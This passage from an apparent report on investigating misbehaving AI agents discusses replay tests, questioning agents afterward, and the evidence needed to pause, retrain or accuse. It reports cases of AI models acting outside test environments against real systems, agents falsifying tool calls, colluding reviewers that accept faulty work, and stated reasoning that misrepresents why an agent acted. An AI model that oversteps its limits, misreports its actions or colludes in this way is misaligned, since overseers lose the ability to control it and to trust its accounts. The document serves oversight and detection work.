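An agent's reasoning can still be wrong about why it acted. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had attacked real systems during security tests because they believed they were in a simulation. It later concluded that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. When researchers showed copies of Claude Mythos 5 each tool output from one incident on its own, the copies judged 79 percent to be signs of a real system. In its reasoning during the incident,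 the model had recognised only 1 percent.

Anthropic then replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs that the systems were real. At one point, the share of replays in which the model's reasoning mentioned that they might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent. The share in which the model acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45 percent, so the stated belief probably did not drive that conduct. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet made the model abandon its original plan.

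Each of these incidents involved a single agent, but the same problem arises with a reviewer that says it accepted work because the evidence was good. The operator can test that explanation by replaying the episode with worse evidence. If the reviewer still accepts the work but gives a different reason, its first explanation was incomplete.

Questioning agents afterward has similar limits. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm 27 percent of the time when researchers described its answer as a private note, compared with 13 percent otherwise. An investigator should therefore vary the wording and ask mainly about facts that the log can confirm, such as whether a message arrived. The investigator should also check the log independently, since agents at OpenAI falsified some of their tool calls. Silence is weak evidence of innocence, because agents in the review game often broke the rule without mentioning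 any coordination.

### How much evidence each response needs

Pausing a run needs the least evidence because the operator can reverse it. It makes sense when the expected harm it prevents exceeds the expected harm of a needless pause. If letting a colluding group continue would do 50 times as much damage as pausing an honest one, the operator should pause when the probability of collusion exceeds 1/51, or about 2 percent. In the earlier example with 100,000 groups, flags from two independent monitors would easily justify a pause, but flags from two monitors with a shared cause of false alarms would not. The operator should save the agents' full state before pausing, or it may lose the chance to run the tests.

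An operator needs stronger evidence of the conduct before retraining the agents, but does not need to prove an agreement. The operator should be able to reproduce the behaviour in fresh runs and show that a faulty task did not cause it. Retraining was not needed in the review game. Once complete logs were let through, colluding agents accepted deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases.

When the task cannot be fixed, retraining can work even if each agent broke the rule independently. Luo and colleagues rewarded Qwen3.6 for basing its verdicts on the complete log, and mutual acceptance without the log fell from 65 percent of episodes to 1 percent. The trained model still accepted as often as before when it had the log, so it had not simply learned to reject everything. Retraining based on a wrong diagnosis could leave the problem in place or damage useful teamwork, so the operator should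 also test the new model on honest teams.

To accuse a firm of coordinating with another, an investigator needs evidence of contact or shared private information, records that the accused agents could not have altered, and a comparison showing that common costs or a common model are unlikely to explain the agents' behavior. A replay can show that one firm's agent responds to another's message, but outsiders can run it only if they obtain the agent's prompts, memory and model version. Even then, the replay shows only how the agent behaves, and a court still has to decide whether the firms had an agreement.

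A firm that suspects its own pricing agent should act on much weaker evidence. In the US and the EU, full immunity from cartel penalties generally goes only to the first member to come forward, so a firm that waits for the results of every replay before calling a lawyer may lose that immunity to a competitor that confesses first.
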